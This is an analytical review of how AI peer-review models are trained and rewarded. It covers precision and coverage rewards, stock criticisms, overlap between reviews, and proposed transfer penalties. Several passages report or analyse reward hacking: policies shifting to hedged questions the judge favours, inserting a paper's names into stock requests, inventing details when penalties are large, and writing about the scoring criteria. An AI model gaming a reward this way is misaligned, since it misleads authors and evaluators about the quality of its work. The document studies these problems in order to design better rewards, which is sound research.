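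Precision was higher without the substance judge (52.8%, against 47.4% with it), although the argument implies it should have been lower. Without a check on importance, the policy could have filled its reviews with sound but minor requests, which the grader would have rejected. The coverage reward may have discouraged such requests instead, because every criticism on the reference list is substantive. This model may also have written fewer criticisms. Ryu and colleagues report single training runs, however, so a five-point difference could be chance.

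When only matches counted towards precision, the model covered nearly as much of the list, but its precision was no better than after fine-tuning. Rewarding the model for criticisms that resembled correct ones evidently didn't teach it to make correct criticisms.

Rewarding each point separately also worked less well, with an F1 of 37.1. The policy wrote one point at a time and could choose to stop, but stopping before it had covered the whole list brought a penalty of up to 0.5, in proportion to the share still missing. In the earlier example, the table criticism averaged −0.34 under these rewards when it wasn't on the list. Until the review had covered about a third of the list, writing that criticism would therefore score better than stopping.

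### Questions in place of assertions

Reinforcement learning also changed how PaperCritic words its criticisms. Ryu and colleagues read its reviews, picked out three recurring patterns and counted them. The last two columns give the percentage-point difference between PaperCritic's criticisms that contain a pattern and those that don't.

| Pattern | Share of points after fine-tuning | Share after reinforcement learning | Difference in soundness | Difference in matches with the list |
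|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "can you" | 0.0% | 71.9% | +15.5 | +6.0 |
| Contains "but it is unclear that" | 0.3% | 41.9% | +10.8 | +7.1 |
| Complains about inconsistent notation or equations | 0.3% | 9.5% | −25.1 | −12.5 |

The first two rows fit the argument well. A policy whose judge rejects any point with a false premise learned to ask for evidence and express doubt, and points worded that way were sound more often. A likely explanation is that a question commits the reviewer to less, since it often assumes only that the paper lacks the evidence. Wording alone shouldn't have helped, because under the data-labelling instructions a false premise still counts as false when it is put as a polite question. The training judge's shorter instructions omit this rule, but that judge had learned from the labels.

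Part of the difference in soundness may come from the third pattern. If none of the notation complaints contained "can you", they made up about a third of the review points without the phrase and lowered that group's average soundness. In that case, leaving them out would reduce the difference from 15.5 to about 10 points.

The feedback loop in GRPO can't by itself explain the spread of "can you", since the loop reinforces whatever is already common and the fine-tuned model almost never used the phrase. But the policy wrote more than 10,000 reviews during training, so even a very rare phrase would have appeared a few times. To grow from there to 71.9%, the phrase probably needed consistently higher reward, or a boost from similar phrases that training was also reinforcing.

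The content of the quoted questions doesn't fit the argument. One is the request about backdoor attacks mentioned earlier. In another, the reviewer accepts Proposition 1, a formal result in a paper on generalisation, but says it is unclear whether the result has the practical meaning the authors give it. Neither would make sense in a review of another paper. A sentence pattern like "can you provide evidence that this mechanism works" suits many papers, but the judge still has to look for specific evidence in each one.

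The other measurements also suggest that the points were specific. Points with "can you" matched the reference list more often, and a match requires a point to be at least as specific as the listed criticism. The average point also grew from about 94 tokens to 157, while a stock request for more baselines needs only a few words. But longer points aren't necessarily more specific, and Ryu and colleagues quote only one example of each pattern, so we don't know what share of the 71.9% were generic questions.

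The growth in notation complaints is harder to reconcile with the argument that error-prone criticisms should become rarer. One possible reason is that F1 applies to the whole review, so a bad point in a good review becomes more likely along with the rest. The soundness judge used in training may also have accepted complaints about equations that GPT-5.4 later rejected, since the two agreed only moderately. And when success means covering a listed criticism, points that often fail can still raise F1, although notation complaints matched the list less often than other points.

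Ryu and colleagues describe the change as style narrowing and leave its causes to future work. They counted the patterns only in the fine-tuned model and in PaperCritic. Counting them in the model trained without the soundness judge would more directly test whether questions spread because the judge rejects false assertions. If so, questions should be much rarer in that model's reviews.

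## Repeated criticisms in AI-written reviews

Most of the AI-written reviews that researchers have collected come from general-purpose models not trained on the rewards described above. These reviews can show how often models without this training make criticisms that fit any paper, but not what the training changes.

### Stock phrases

For *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, three models reviewed 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026: Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking and GPT-5. The researchers then searched the weaknesses and suggestions in each review for phrases that would suit almost any machine learning paper. Their examples are:

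- "more detailed/comprehensive analysis"
- "hyperparameter sensitivity" (how much the results depend on settings that the authors chose)
- "comparison with more recent work"
- "real-world datasets/scenarios"
- "computational cost"

The table shows how many reviews contained each phrase, from the rarest phrase to the most common.

| Reviewer | Reviews containing a given phrase | Average length of a review |
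|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 9 to 37 of 50 | 1,893 words |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 to 24 of 50 | 2,579 words |
| GPT-5 | 0 to 8 of 50 | 3,447 words |
| Human referees | at most 14 of 192 | 454 words |

One review by Llama said the paper "could benefit from a more comprehensive analysis of hyperparameter sensitivity", although the prompt had told all three models to avoid boilerplate and keep only their least generic points.

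The length of Llama's reviews doesn't explain their repetition. Each human review was much shorter and had less room for stock phrases, but each paper had nearly four of these reviews. Together they ran to about 1,740 words, close to the length of one Llama review. Yet the most common phrase came up in human reviews of at most 14 of the 50 papers, compared with 37 for Llama. GPT-5 wrote the longest reviews and used the phrases least.

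Counting phrases is a crude way to find generic criticisms, because "computational cost" could be part of a precise objection to one paper's method, and a reviewer can ask for more baselines without using any phrase on the list. The researchers also counted references to numbered figures, tables, sections and equations. GPT-5 averaged about 113 per review, Qwen 28, Llama 0.4 and human referees 1.3. Human referees made few of these references but also used few stock phrases, so a review can lack such references without being generic.

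Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found similar repetition in newer models. They had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR 2026 papers and looked for word sequences that recurred across papers. GPT's most common phrase, "if not, can you comment on", appeared in its reviews of 13.3% of papers, and Claude's, "how does the method handle", in its reviews of 21.7%. The most common phrases in human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of papers.

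Some of the repeated questions, such as "can you provide more details", would fit any paper. But "how does the method handle" is only the start of a question, and the rest may be specific to one paper. The same is true of the "can you" questions that PaperCritic learned to ask.

A judge may not mark a review down for stock phrases. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, GPT-5 also graded the ICLR reviews from 1 to 7, with access to the full paper. Its instructions listed a review that would apply to any paper as an example of the lowest grade. Llama's reviews still averaged 3.5, the same as the human reviews, while Qwen's averaged 5.8 and GPT-5's own averaged 6.7. On a separate scale from 1 to 5, based partly on whether comments were detailed and specific to the paper, Llama scored 3.4 and human referees 3.2.

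GPT-5 may favour reviews written in a style like its own. A review can also contain a few stock criticisms without being generic as a whole. On *Nature Communications* papers, GPT-5 graded Llama's reviews lower than human ones, at 3.0 against 4.6. But if the ICLR grades were used as a training reward, Llama's reviews, despite their stock phrases, would receive at least as much reward as human reviews.

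### More requests for experiments

Phrase counts miss criticisms that make the same point in different words. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) grouped criticisms by meaning instead. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed the same 300 ICLR 2026 papers. Another model converted every weakness in the AI and human reviews into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A clustering algorithm then sorted the embeddings into 14 groups, and the researchers read the weaknesses in each group to name it.

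Criticism of weak experimental comparisons with baselines was particularly common in the models' reviews, while human referees more often complained that authors had not analysed how much computation their methods required. Across all reviewers, the most common themes included limitations of the theory, doubts about benchmarks and limited novelty. One of the 14 groups of criticisms covered missing ablations and missing tests of hyperparameter sensitivity, but Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez don't single it out as more common among the models.

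This supports the idea that AI reviewers lean towards requesting baselines, but a theme is much broader than a single criticism. "Add more baselines" and "compare with random deletion at the same size" would probably fall under the same theme, although the second applies to far fewer papers. Human referees also have favourite criticisms, such as questions about computing costs.

Models and people also differ in what they ask authors to do. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, another model, GPT-5.5, split each review into separate weaknesses and recorded any action that the reviewer explicitly recommended. The last four columns show each type's share of those actions.

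| Reviewer | Weaknesses with a recommended action | Run a new experiment | Analyse results further | Clarify something | Rewrite text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human referees | 69% | 21% | 15% | 40% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 31% | 30% | 28% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 98% | 30% | 22% | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 97% | 30% | 31% | 30% | 4% |

Human referees asked for a new experiment in about 14% of the weaknesses they raised, and the models did so in 29% to 31% (the product of the first two percentages in each row). Part of this difference may come from the prompt for the ICLR reviews, which instructed the models to give actionable criticism and to say exactly what was missing if the experiments were insufficient. Human referees most often recommended clarification, which can also be generic, since almost any paper has something that its authors could explain better.

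The criticisms that ICLR papers receive have changed in the same direction. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used a language model to extract and classify the criticisms in reviews for the 2020 to 2027 conferences. Between 2020–2022 and 2027, requests about the scope of experiments rose from 13% to 18% of criticisms, and requests about statistical rigour rose from 2% to 7%. Complaints about clarity fell from 24% to 10%, and complaints about typos fell from 6% to 1%.

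We would expect this change if more referees let models write their reviews. But these figures combine human and AI-written reviews, and the change could have other causes. For instance, authors who use language models to polish their papers probably leave fewer typos.

### Possible sources of generic criticism

Nobody needs to reward a model for reviewing to make it ask for more baselines. It could learn the habit at three earlier points:

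- **Pretraining.** A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text, which may include the reviews that ICLR publishes. If referees often ask for more experiments, a model that predicts their reviews well will write such requests too.
- **General post-training.** Developers then train models to give answers that people or other judges prefer. If judges like thorough criticism and dislike errors, this could favour safe requests even though few of the tasks involve scientific papers.
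- **The prompt.** Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez told their models to be as comprehensive as possible when listing strong and weak points. A model that has run out of specific criticisms can follow that instruction by adding generic ones.

The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the three models that reviewed the 50 ICLR papers had the same instructions but differed greatly in their use of stock phrases. Neither those models nor the ones that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested could search the web, which may also matter. Without a search, asking for a "comparison with more recent work" is easier than naming a rival method published last month.

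These studies can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. To isolate the effect of a reviewing reward, researchers would have to compare the same model's criticisms of the same papers before and after training on that reward, and check how many other papers each criticism would fit.

### Sensitivity to the quality of the paper

A reviewer that made the same criticisms of every paper would find as much wrong with an excellent paper as with a poor one. In *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested how much reviews change with the quality of the paper. They ranked papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, by their human referees' scores. From the papers whose referees largely agreed, they selected those near the top, middle and bottom of the ranking and called them good, borderline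 and weak.

Their measure is the number of scientific entities in a section of the review. An entity is a named task, method, metric, material or other scientific term. A separate program extracted the entities. The table gives the averages for ICLR 2025.

| Section and reviewer | Good papers | Borderline papers | Weak papers | Change from good to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses, human referees | 9.12 | 11.20 | 13.68 | +50% |
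| Weaknesses, GPT-4o | 3.70 | 3.87 | 3.91 | +5.7% |
| Strengths, human referees | 6.04 | 4.46 | 3.47 | −42.5% |
| Strengths, GPT-4o | 6.99 | 7.29 | 7.28 | +4.1% |

Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o wrote almost equally detailed lists of weaknesses whatever the quality of the paper, and that the other four models they tested gave similar results. All five models are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the others include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

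The comparison also favours human referees, because Li and colleagues used the referees' own scores to decide which papers were weak. A referee who gives a low score will usually write more to justify it, so some of the 50% increase comes from how the papers were sorted. And because the measure counts entities without comparing them, a reviewer could name an entirely different set of four relevant methods in each review and still appear insensitive.

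Some newer models do respond to quality, at least in their ratings. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, GPT-5's ratings of the 50 ICLR papers had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human ratings, compared with 0.13 for Qwen's and −0.01 for Llama's. Llama, which used the most stock phrases, also gave nearly the same rating to everything, averaging 8.00 for accepted papers and 8.03 for rejected ones. Both patterns would make sense if Llama understood little of what it read, but three models are too few to establish a link between them.

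The three models that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested all rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. Unlike the human referees' ratings, none of the models' ratings distinguished papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters. These results cover only ratings, and a model can rate papers sensibly while making much the same criticisms of each.

### Overlap between two reviews of one paper

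Peer review works better when referees notice different problems. Gusev measured how often they notice the same ones in reviews that conferences and journals actually received, including 299,168 from ICLR. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, listed the criticisms in each review. It then compared the lists for each paper and grouped criticisms that the authors could answer with one fix or one reply. If reviews A and B raise the sets of problems G_A and G_B, their overlap is

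o(A, B) = |G_A ∩ G_B| / min(|G_A|, |G_B|)

The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. Suppose one review of the translation paper raises four problems, another raises eight, and they share only the one about the Finnish scores. Their overlap is 1/4, or 25%. Unlike the pairwise measure in the 45-scientist study, this measure gives two identical lists an overlap of 100% whatever their length.

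To find AI-written reviews, Gusev used MELD, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote or edited a text. He set its threshold so that it flagged only 0.1% of reviews written before 2023. It flagged all 5,000 reviews that models had written from the paper alone. It also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished, so a flag doesn't show that a model chose the criticisms.

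Two referees may make the same criticism because the paper has an obvious flaw. Gusev allowed for this by comparing pairs of reviews of the same paper. For each paper with at least two flagged and two unflagged reviews, he subtracted the average overlap of the unflagged pairs from that of the flagged pairs. The flagged pairs overlapped by 3.0 percentage points more at ICLR in 2024–2025 (1,161 papers) and by 4.5 points more in 2026–2027 (6,803 papers). These figures don't show a trend, because the earlier reviews were final versions and the later ones came from the discussion phase.

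A regression that also used papers with three reviews put the differences at 2.7 and 7.7 points, so the size of the later gap depends on the method. Gusev tested several other explanations:

- **Similar wording.** Criticisms in the same style might be easier for Luna to match. When Luna polished two human reviews of the same paper, their overlap rose by 0.5 points, and when it rewrote them from an outline, by 0.9 points.
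- **The detector.** MELD might give high scores to people who make common criticisms, whether or not they use AI. But when Gusev flagged the top 45% of scores in ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2023, before ChatGPT could have had much influence, the difference was negative or close to zero.
- **Shorter lists.** If the shorter review of the translation paper had raised only two problems, overlap would have been 50% with still only one shared. Comparing pairs with lists of the same lengths, flagged pairs shared 0.12 more problems in the first period and 0.42 more in the second.

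These checks make it likely that the difference is real. They are not evidence that the shared criticisms are poor, because the measure doesn't account for whether they are correct.

Overlap among all ICLR reviews, flagged or not, rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027, while the share of flagged reviews rose from 44.6% to 62.7%. Overlap between pairs of unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Gusev calculates that if overlap had risen only that much across all pairs, the total increase would have been 3.7 points instead of 9.3. He suggests that some referees may take criticisms from a model and reword them, which would make them undetectable, but he calls this speculation.

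Overlap still rose from 11.1% to 20.6% even when Gusev kept only criticisms that named something concrete in the paper, such as a table, a dataset or a particular baseline.

One weakness of the measurement is that three other language models, but no person, checked how Luna grouped criticisms, because no suitable human labels existed. Another is that AI systems wrote all of the study's code and text, under human supervision. When each of the other models extracted and grouped the criticisms on its own, it also found more overlap in flagged pairs and a rise between 2026 and 2027, though the amounts varied.

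Baumann and colleagues measured agreement between reviews of the same paper without extracting individual criticisms. They converted each whole review into an embedding, calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of reviews of the same paper, and called the average IntraSim. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. IntraSim was 0.811 for the human reviews of their 60 papers and 0.882 for the AI reviews. When they kept only the weaknesses and questions, the difference grew relative to the variation between papers.

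All the AI reviews in this simulation came from two models with one fixed prompt, and Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that more varied prompts might have produced more varied reviews. The measure also mixes content with style, so two reviews can score highly because they use similar language about different faults. In Gusev's data, the overlap in criticisms between ICLR reviews of the same paper nearly doubled between 2026 and 2027, but their embedding similarity hardly changed.

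### Repetition across papers

Overlap between reviewers on one paper is weak evidence of whether a reviewer repeats itself from paper to paper. Suppose two pairs of reviewers read the same 100 papers, and each reviewer makes one criticism per paper. In the first pair, both reviewers always point out the paper's most serious error, which is different every time. In the second pair, one reviewer always asks for more baselines and the other always asks for more datasets.

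| | Overlap between the two reviews of each paper | Papers on which each reviewer repeats its usual criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Both find the most serious error | 100% | None |
| One asks for baselines, the other for datasets | 0% | All |

A conference that used only the overlap measure would prefer the second pair, even if those reviewers hadn't read any of the papers. High overlap doesn't show careful reading, because two reviewers who always ask for more baselines would also score 100%.

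Baumann and colleagues measured repetition across papers with InterSim, the average cosine similarity between reviews of different papers. They calculated it for all 75,800 reviews of ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram, a commercial detector, had labelled 15,899 of these as fully AI-generated. The reviews labelled AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486 to one another, compared with 0.467 for the rest, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. If the similarities are roughly normally distributed, a random pair of AI reviews is more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

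The effect was small but appeared in all 21 of the conference's subject areas. It grew to 0.35 standard deviations when Baumann and colleagues kept only the weaknesses and questions, so it didn't come only from similar summaries or praise.

The simulation on 60 papers produced a much larger effect. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. But each model's reviews came from one prompt and format, while the human reviews came from many different people. A single referee's reviews of many papers would also be similar in phrasing and layout, so a fairer test would compare each model with individual referees.

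Gusev also compared reviews of different papers in the same subject area and found that their average similarity changed little between 2020 and 2027, even as flagged reviews became a majority. This is consistent with the difference of about 0.02 in the ICLR 2026 reviews, which would barely change the average if it applies only to pairs in which a model wrote both reviews.

Similar embeddings still don't show that two reviews make the same criticism, but one of Gusev's checks tests for this more directly. He assembled sets of four ICLR reviews, each of a different paper, and had Luna group their criticisms as if all four were about one paper. Overlap was only 0.2% in 2026 and 0.1% in 2027. If many criticisms had been just "add more baselines", Luna should have matched far more of them.

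Gusev ran this check to make sure that Luna wasn't merging unrelated criticisms, not to find generic ones, and the check combined human and AI reviews. Luna had listed each criticism with the datasets, methods and other details the referee mentioned, and could group two criticisms only if one fix would answer both. Requests for more translation baselines and for more image-recognition baselines would therefore normally count as different problems, even if a reviewer had changed only the name of the task.

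## Penalties for criticisms that transfer to other papers

A judge that reads one paper can't tell whether a criticism would fit others, but a designer can run the same judge on other papers too. A transfer penalty is a deduction from the reward that grows with the share of other papers for which the judge would also accept the criticism. For each review point, it would work as follows:

1. The judge checks the point against the paper under review. Its validity, V, is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise.
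2. The judge checks the same point against n other papers, as if a referee had written it about each of them.
3. If the judge accepts it for k of those papers, the estimated transfer rate is T = k / n.
4. The point earns V − λT, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

Nobody appears to have published a training run with such a penalty, so the numbers in the examples below are invented. The penalty would complement the training methods that preserve variety, because those methods only compare reviews of the same paper.

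### How large the penalty should be

Suppose the baseline request has an average V of 0.95 and a T of 0.90, while the table criticism has an average V of 0.60 and a T of 0.05. They earn the same when

0.95 − 0.90λ = 0.60 − 0.05λ

which gives λ = 0.35 / 0.85, or about 0.41. Above that, the table criticism earns more. The last column of the table adds a false claim about a table, with a V of 0 and a T of 0.05.

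| λ | Baseline request | Table criticism | False claim about a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.57 | −0.04 |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 1.20 | −0.13 | 0.54 | −0.06 |

The penalty can also be too large. Once λ exceeds about 1.12, a false claim earns a higher reward than a request that is nearly always fair, because the false claim fits few other papers and so incurs little penalty. Training would then favor inventing details over asking for a baseline. Duan and Li found that AI reviewers already invent details.

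The range between these limits is narrower for a weak policy. If the judge accepts only 20% of the policy's specific criticisms, λ must be above 0.88 for them to earn more than requests. Deducting 1 for each rejected point, as in the earlier examples, doubles both limits.

A designer could avoid the upper limit by multiplying instead of subtracting, so that a point earns V(1 − λT). With λ = 1, the baseline request averages about 0.10 and the table criticism 0.57, while a false claim always earns 0. The judge would also only need to run the transfer test on points it had accepted.

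Subtracting the penalty would change the advantages GRPO computes for the earlier group of eight reviews, in which the judge accepted all four baseline requests but only two of the four specific claims. With λ at 0.7, each request gets a reward of 0.37, each correct specific claim 0.965 and each wrong one −0.035. Their advantages are −0.13, +1.53 and −1.27 respectively, so the advantages of the four specific claims add up to +0.53 instead of −2.31. With λ at 0.5, they would still add up to −0.42, because the judge accepted only half of the specific claims, which raises the threshold for λ to 0.59.

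### When a common criticism is the right one

A missing baseline can be a paper's most serious flaw, as it is in the translation paper, which compares its smaller system only with the original. With λ at 0.7, a request for the baseline receives an average reward of 0.32, so the policy would learn to leave out the comment the authors most need.

This problem is smaller if the transfer test checks importance as well as truth. A judge that checks only for errors will accept a request for baselines for almost any paper. If the judge also checks whether the missing baseline threatens a main claim, it might accept the request for only 30% of the other papers, and the request's reward would be 0.95 − 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.74. But some serious flaws are also common. If most papers in a field draw conclusions from a single training run, criticizing them for it is correct and important, but the penalty still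 applies.

Designers could exempt a criticism from the penalty if the judge confirms it against the paper. If the criticism is that an experiment is missing, the judge would also have to identify a claim in the paper that depends on that experiment. Otherwise, nearly every request for an experiment would qualify, since the judge would only have to confirm that the experiment was missing.

If a reference list exists, it is simpler to exempt points that match it from the penalty, but broad entries would exempt broad requests. The penalty could also allow one transferable point per review without a deduction, much as *ClaimDiff-RL* allows some uncertain phrases in captions. The policy would then probably put one stock request in every review, which may be an acceptable tradeoff for keeping the useful transferable points.

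### Stock requests with the paper's own terms

The policy could also lower T without finding anything new. For example, it might write "add more baselines for the smaller Finnish translation system", which the judge would reject for an image recognition paper because it has no such system. If T falls from 0.90 to 0.05, the request scores 0.92 with λ at 0.7, compared with 0.57 for the table criticism. The penalty would then mainly teach the policy to insert names.

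One response is to remove names from criticisms before testing whether they transfer. The request becomes "add more baselines for the proposed system", and its transfer rate goes back up. The table criticism becomes "the new system scores below the original on one test set, but the conclusion says they are equal on every test set". Few papers contain that contradiction, so the criticism's transfer rate stays low if the judge checks each paper for it. Checking for the contradiction is harder than noticing that a paper has no Finnish scores, and a careless judge might accept the criticism too often.

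Removing names can also make a useful request look generic. One training example in *ActReview* concerns a paper that combines two training terms, SIR and AIR, to make a model more robust. The suggestion is to test SIR alone, AIR alone and both together under identical settings. Without the names, it would fit almost any paper that combines two components, even though it specifies exactly which experiment to run.

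Giving the judge better instructions might help. Ryu and colleagues face a similar problem when they decide whether a criticism covers an entry on their reference list. Their matcher requires the criticism to be at least as specific as the entry. Its instructions define specificity by the scope of the issue, so extra length, technical details, examples, citations and proposed experiments don't by themselves make a criticism more specific.

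Under that rule, the request about the Finnish system is still too broad to match an entry about the missing comparison with random deletion. A transfer test could use the same instructions. But the model that did the matching in training agreed only moderately with GPT-5.4 (an average correlation of 0.61 across ratings of relatedness and specificity), so some padded requests would probably get through.

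### Which papers to compare with

The choice of comparison papers can change which criticism gets the highest reward. The next table adds a request to "compare with random deletion at the same size", which applies to most papers on shrinking models but few others. The rewards use λ = 0.7.

| Criticism | V | T, random papers | Reward | T, papers on shrinking models | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
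| Add more baselines | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Compare with random deletion | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Table criticism | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

If the penalty tests criticisms against random papers, the policy can avoid it by learning one stock request for each subfield. Testing against close neighbours prevents this. It also makes it harder to disguise a stock request by adding the paper's own terms, since a request about "the translation system" also fits other translation papers. However, close neighbours are more likely to share real flaws with the paper under review, so the penalty falls more heavily on correct criticisms. A mixture of neighbours and random papers would be a reasonable starting point.

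Closely related papers may be hard to find in current training datasets. The 989 papers in PaperSound-23K have 242 different research-area labels. The ten largest named areas contain 358 papers, and another 121 are labelled "Other". The remaining 510 papers are spread over 231 labels, or about two per label. A designer could add papers from elsewhere, because the transfer test needs only their text, not their reviews.

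T also depends on the quality of the comparison papers. If they are all excellent, few lack important baselines, so even a stock request for more baselines has a low T when the judge weighs importance. If they are all poor, many correct criticisms have a high T.

Chance also affects T when n is small. With five comparison papers and a true transfer rate of 0.90, the judge accepts the request for all five about 59% of the time. In a group of eight equally good requests, chance could cause all the differences in reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would enlarge them. Using the same comparison papers for every review in a group would remove most of this noise.

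### The cost in judge calls

Ryu and colleagues already used about four model calls to score each review point, and they dedicated three of their eight GPUs to calculating rewards.

The policy wrote more than 10,000 reviews in training, with about eight points per review. Checking the soundness of each point against five other papers would add at least 400,000 calls, each with a whole paper as input. Checking importance as well could triple that number.

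Designers could reduce the cost in several ways:

- Test only the points that the judge accepts for the paper under review. By the end of PaperCritic's training, that would be about half of them.
- Run the transfer test on a random sample of reviews and leave the others without a penalty.
- Train a small model to predict T from the text of the point alone.

A small predictor seems plausible because people can often recognize a stock request without reading any papers. Ryu and colleagues trained their small soundness judge similarly, on about 16,300 of GPT-5.4's verdicts. But a predictor that never reads the comparison papers is easier to fool with names and numbers, so designers would have to keep checking it against the full test as the policy changes.

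### Telling the judge to penalise generic criticism

Telling the judge to penalize generic criticism would take much less work. Ryu and colleagues did this in the preference reward they built to compare with their own. The judge, a 35-billion-parameter model, read the paper and compared the policy's review with an equally long list of criticisms by human referees. They told it to penalize false premises, repetition and generic criticism, and not to favour longer or more polished prose.

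The resulting model's F1 was at most about half of PaperCritic's, and its precision was at most 24.9%, barely higher than after fine-tuning. It also wrote shorter criticisms and fewer of them, about five per paper compared with eight for PaperCritic.

This is weak evidence against the instruction itself, because the preference judge still gave only one verdict per review. The human criticisms may also have been too easy to beat, since Ryu and colleagues hadn't filtered them for quality. If all six reviews of a paper win their comparisons, they earn the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. Nobody counted generic criticisms before and after training, so the instruction might have reduced them even though F1 stayed low.

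### A rubric for each paper and weakness

ActReview makes the judge's criteria depend on the paper. Its 8-billion-parameter model was trained on about 40,000 criticisms and the authors' replies to them. Given a paper and one of 17 types of weakness, such as missing comparisons and ablations, the model describes what is wrong and then suggests what to change, where and how.

For each training case, GPT-5.4 reads several attempts by the fine-tuned model and two reference answers, one by a person and one by GPT-5.4. It then writes a rubric with strict conditions and weighted requirements. An answer that breaks a strict condition scores zero, and any other answer gets a weighted score. Because the rubric is based partly on the model's attempts, it can target the mistakes the model tends to make.

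If a rubric for the translation paper required a comparison with random deletion at the same size, "run additional experiments" would earn little or no credit. How strict the rubrics are in practice depends on what GPT-5.4 puts in them.

The ActReview researchers compared four versions of the training, with GPT-5.4 as the grader:

| Training | Technical quality of the diagnosis | Overall quality of the diagnosis | Usefulness of the suggestion for revision | Overall quality of the suggestion |
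|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| One fixed rubric for each task | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Judge without a rubric | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| Separate rubric for each case | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

Training with the fixed rubric gave worse results than no reinforcement learning on three of the four measures, while training with the separate rubrics gave the best results on all four. This supports the idea that general criteria are a poor reward for criticism. But GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics, scored answers during training and graded the final results, so the trained model may partly have learned to write what GPT-5.4 scores highly.

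Human evaluators found a more modest advantage for ActReview. On 200 cases, they preferred its diagnoses to GPT-5.1's 55.8% of the time for specificity and grounding and 49.6% of the time for technical accuracy, counting ties as half. One automatic measure of specificity fell from 0.96 to 0.57 during reinforcement learning, although the accompanying text describes specificity as improved. GPT-5.1 scored 0.31 on that measure.

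ActReview still makes many mistakes. In a separate check of 175 cases from newer papers, 28.0% of its answers contained a technical error and 6.3% contained a severe one. The severe error rate was the lowest among the systems compared.

Another check resembles a transfer test. The researchers assembled 360 cases in which they asked about a weakness that the paper did not have. ActReview correctly made no criticism in 78.3% of them, even though its training data contained no such cases, but it criticized the paper anyway in the other 78 or so. When the weakness was real, it responded in 95.4% of cases. Adding unsupported cases to training would penalize a policy for making criticisms that don't apply to the paper, and would not require calculating T.

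The main limitation is that ActReview doesn't decide which weaknesses to look for. A reviewer that chooses its own criticisms could still choose the safest type every time, and a rubric for that type would only improve how it makes the criticism.

### Rewards for using figures and outside context

*REM-CTX*, a later system by Taechoyotin and Acuna, rewards reviews for agreeing with extra information about the paper. One language model describes the paper's figures, and another assesses the paper's novelty after a search for similar articles. A classifier then labels each sentence of the review as relevant or irrelevant to this information, and as consistent or in conflict with it. For each kind of information, the reward is

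consistent relevant sentences / all relevant sentences

or zero if the review has no relevant sentences.

This reward discourages reviews that never mention the figures, but a review with nine stock requests and one sentence that correctly describes Figure 2 still earns the full reward of 1. A review that makes four detailed comments on the figures earns only 0.75 if the classifier marks one of them as conflicting. The reward is therefore biased against specific statements, just as a reward for precision is.

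A review can also agree with the information it was given without criticizing the paper. The untrained starting model had high correspondence scores because its reviews mostly repeated the information it had received, which fits the trade-off with criticism described earlier. Also, if the model that described a figure misread it, a reviewer who reads the figure correctly loses reward.

The classifiers are only moderately accurate, with F1 scores of 0.69 for figures and 0.66 for novelty. The two correspondence rewards can contribute at most 2 points, while the older reward for kinds of sentence can contribute up to 9. In tests that removed parts of the reward, each correspondence reward improved the kind of agreement it targeted without lowering the other quality scores. None of those scores measures whether a criticism would fit another paper.

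### Scoring specificity directly

A designer could instead train a judge to rate how specific each comment is. In *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate review comments from 1 to 5 on qualities including actionability and grounding, which is how clearly a comment is tied to the paper. The judge is given the scoring criteria and an example for each score along with the comment, so designers can change the criteria without retraining it. It rated every review quality they tested more accurately than the other models in their comparison.

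This would need one call per comment and no comparison papers. However, "Table 3 needs more baselines for Finnish" might get a high score for grounding because it mentions a table and a language, while a transfer test with the names removed would show that it is a stock request. The judge can also learn shortcuts. In early training runs, Şahinuç and colleagues found that models could exploit the reward by writing only about the scoring criteria, and they added a penalty for answers that were too short or too long.

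### Measuring transfer after training

Researchers can use the transfer rate to evaluate a reviewer without training on it. They could take the criticisms a reviewer writes of 100 papers before and after reinforcement learning, remove the names, and test each criticism against its own paper and 20 others. With eight criticisms per paper, that is about 16,000 transfer checks for each version of the reviewer, far fewer than training would need. If training had made the reviewer more generic, T would rise.

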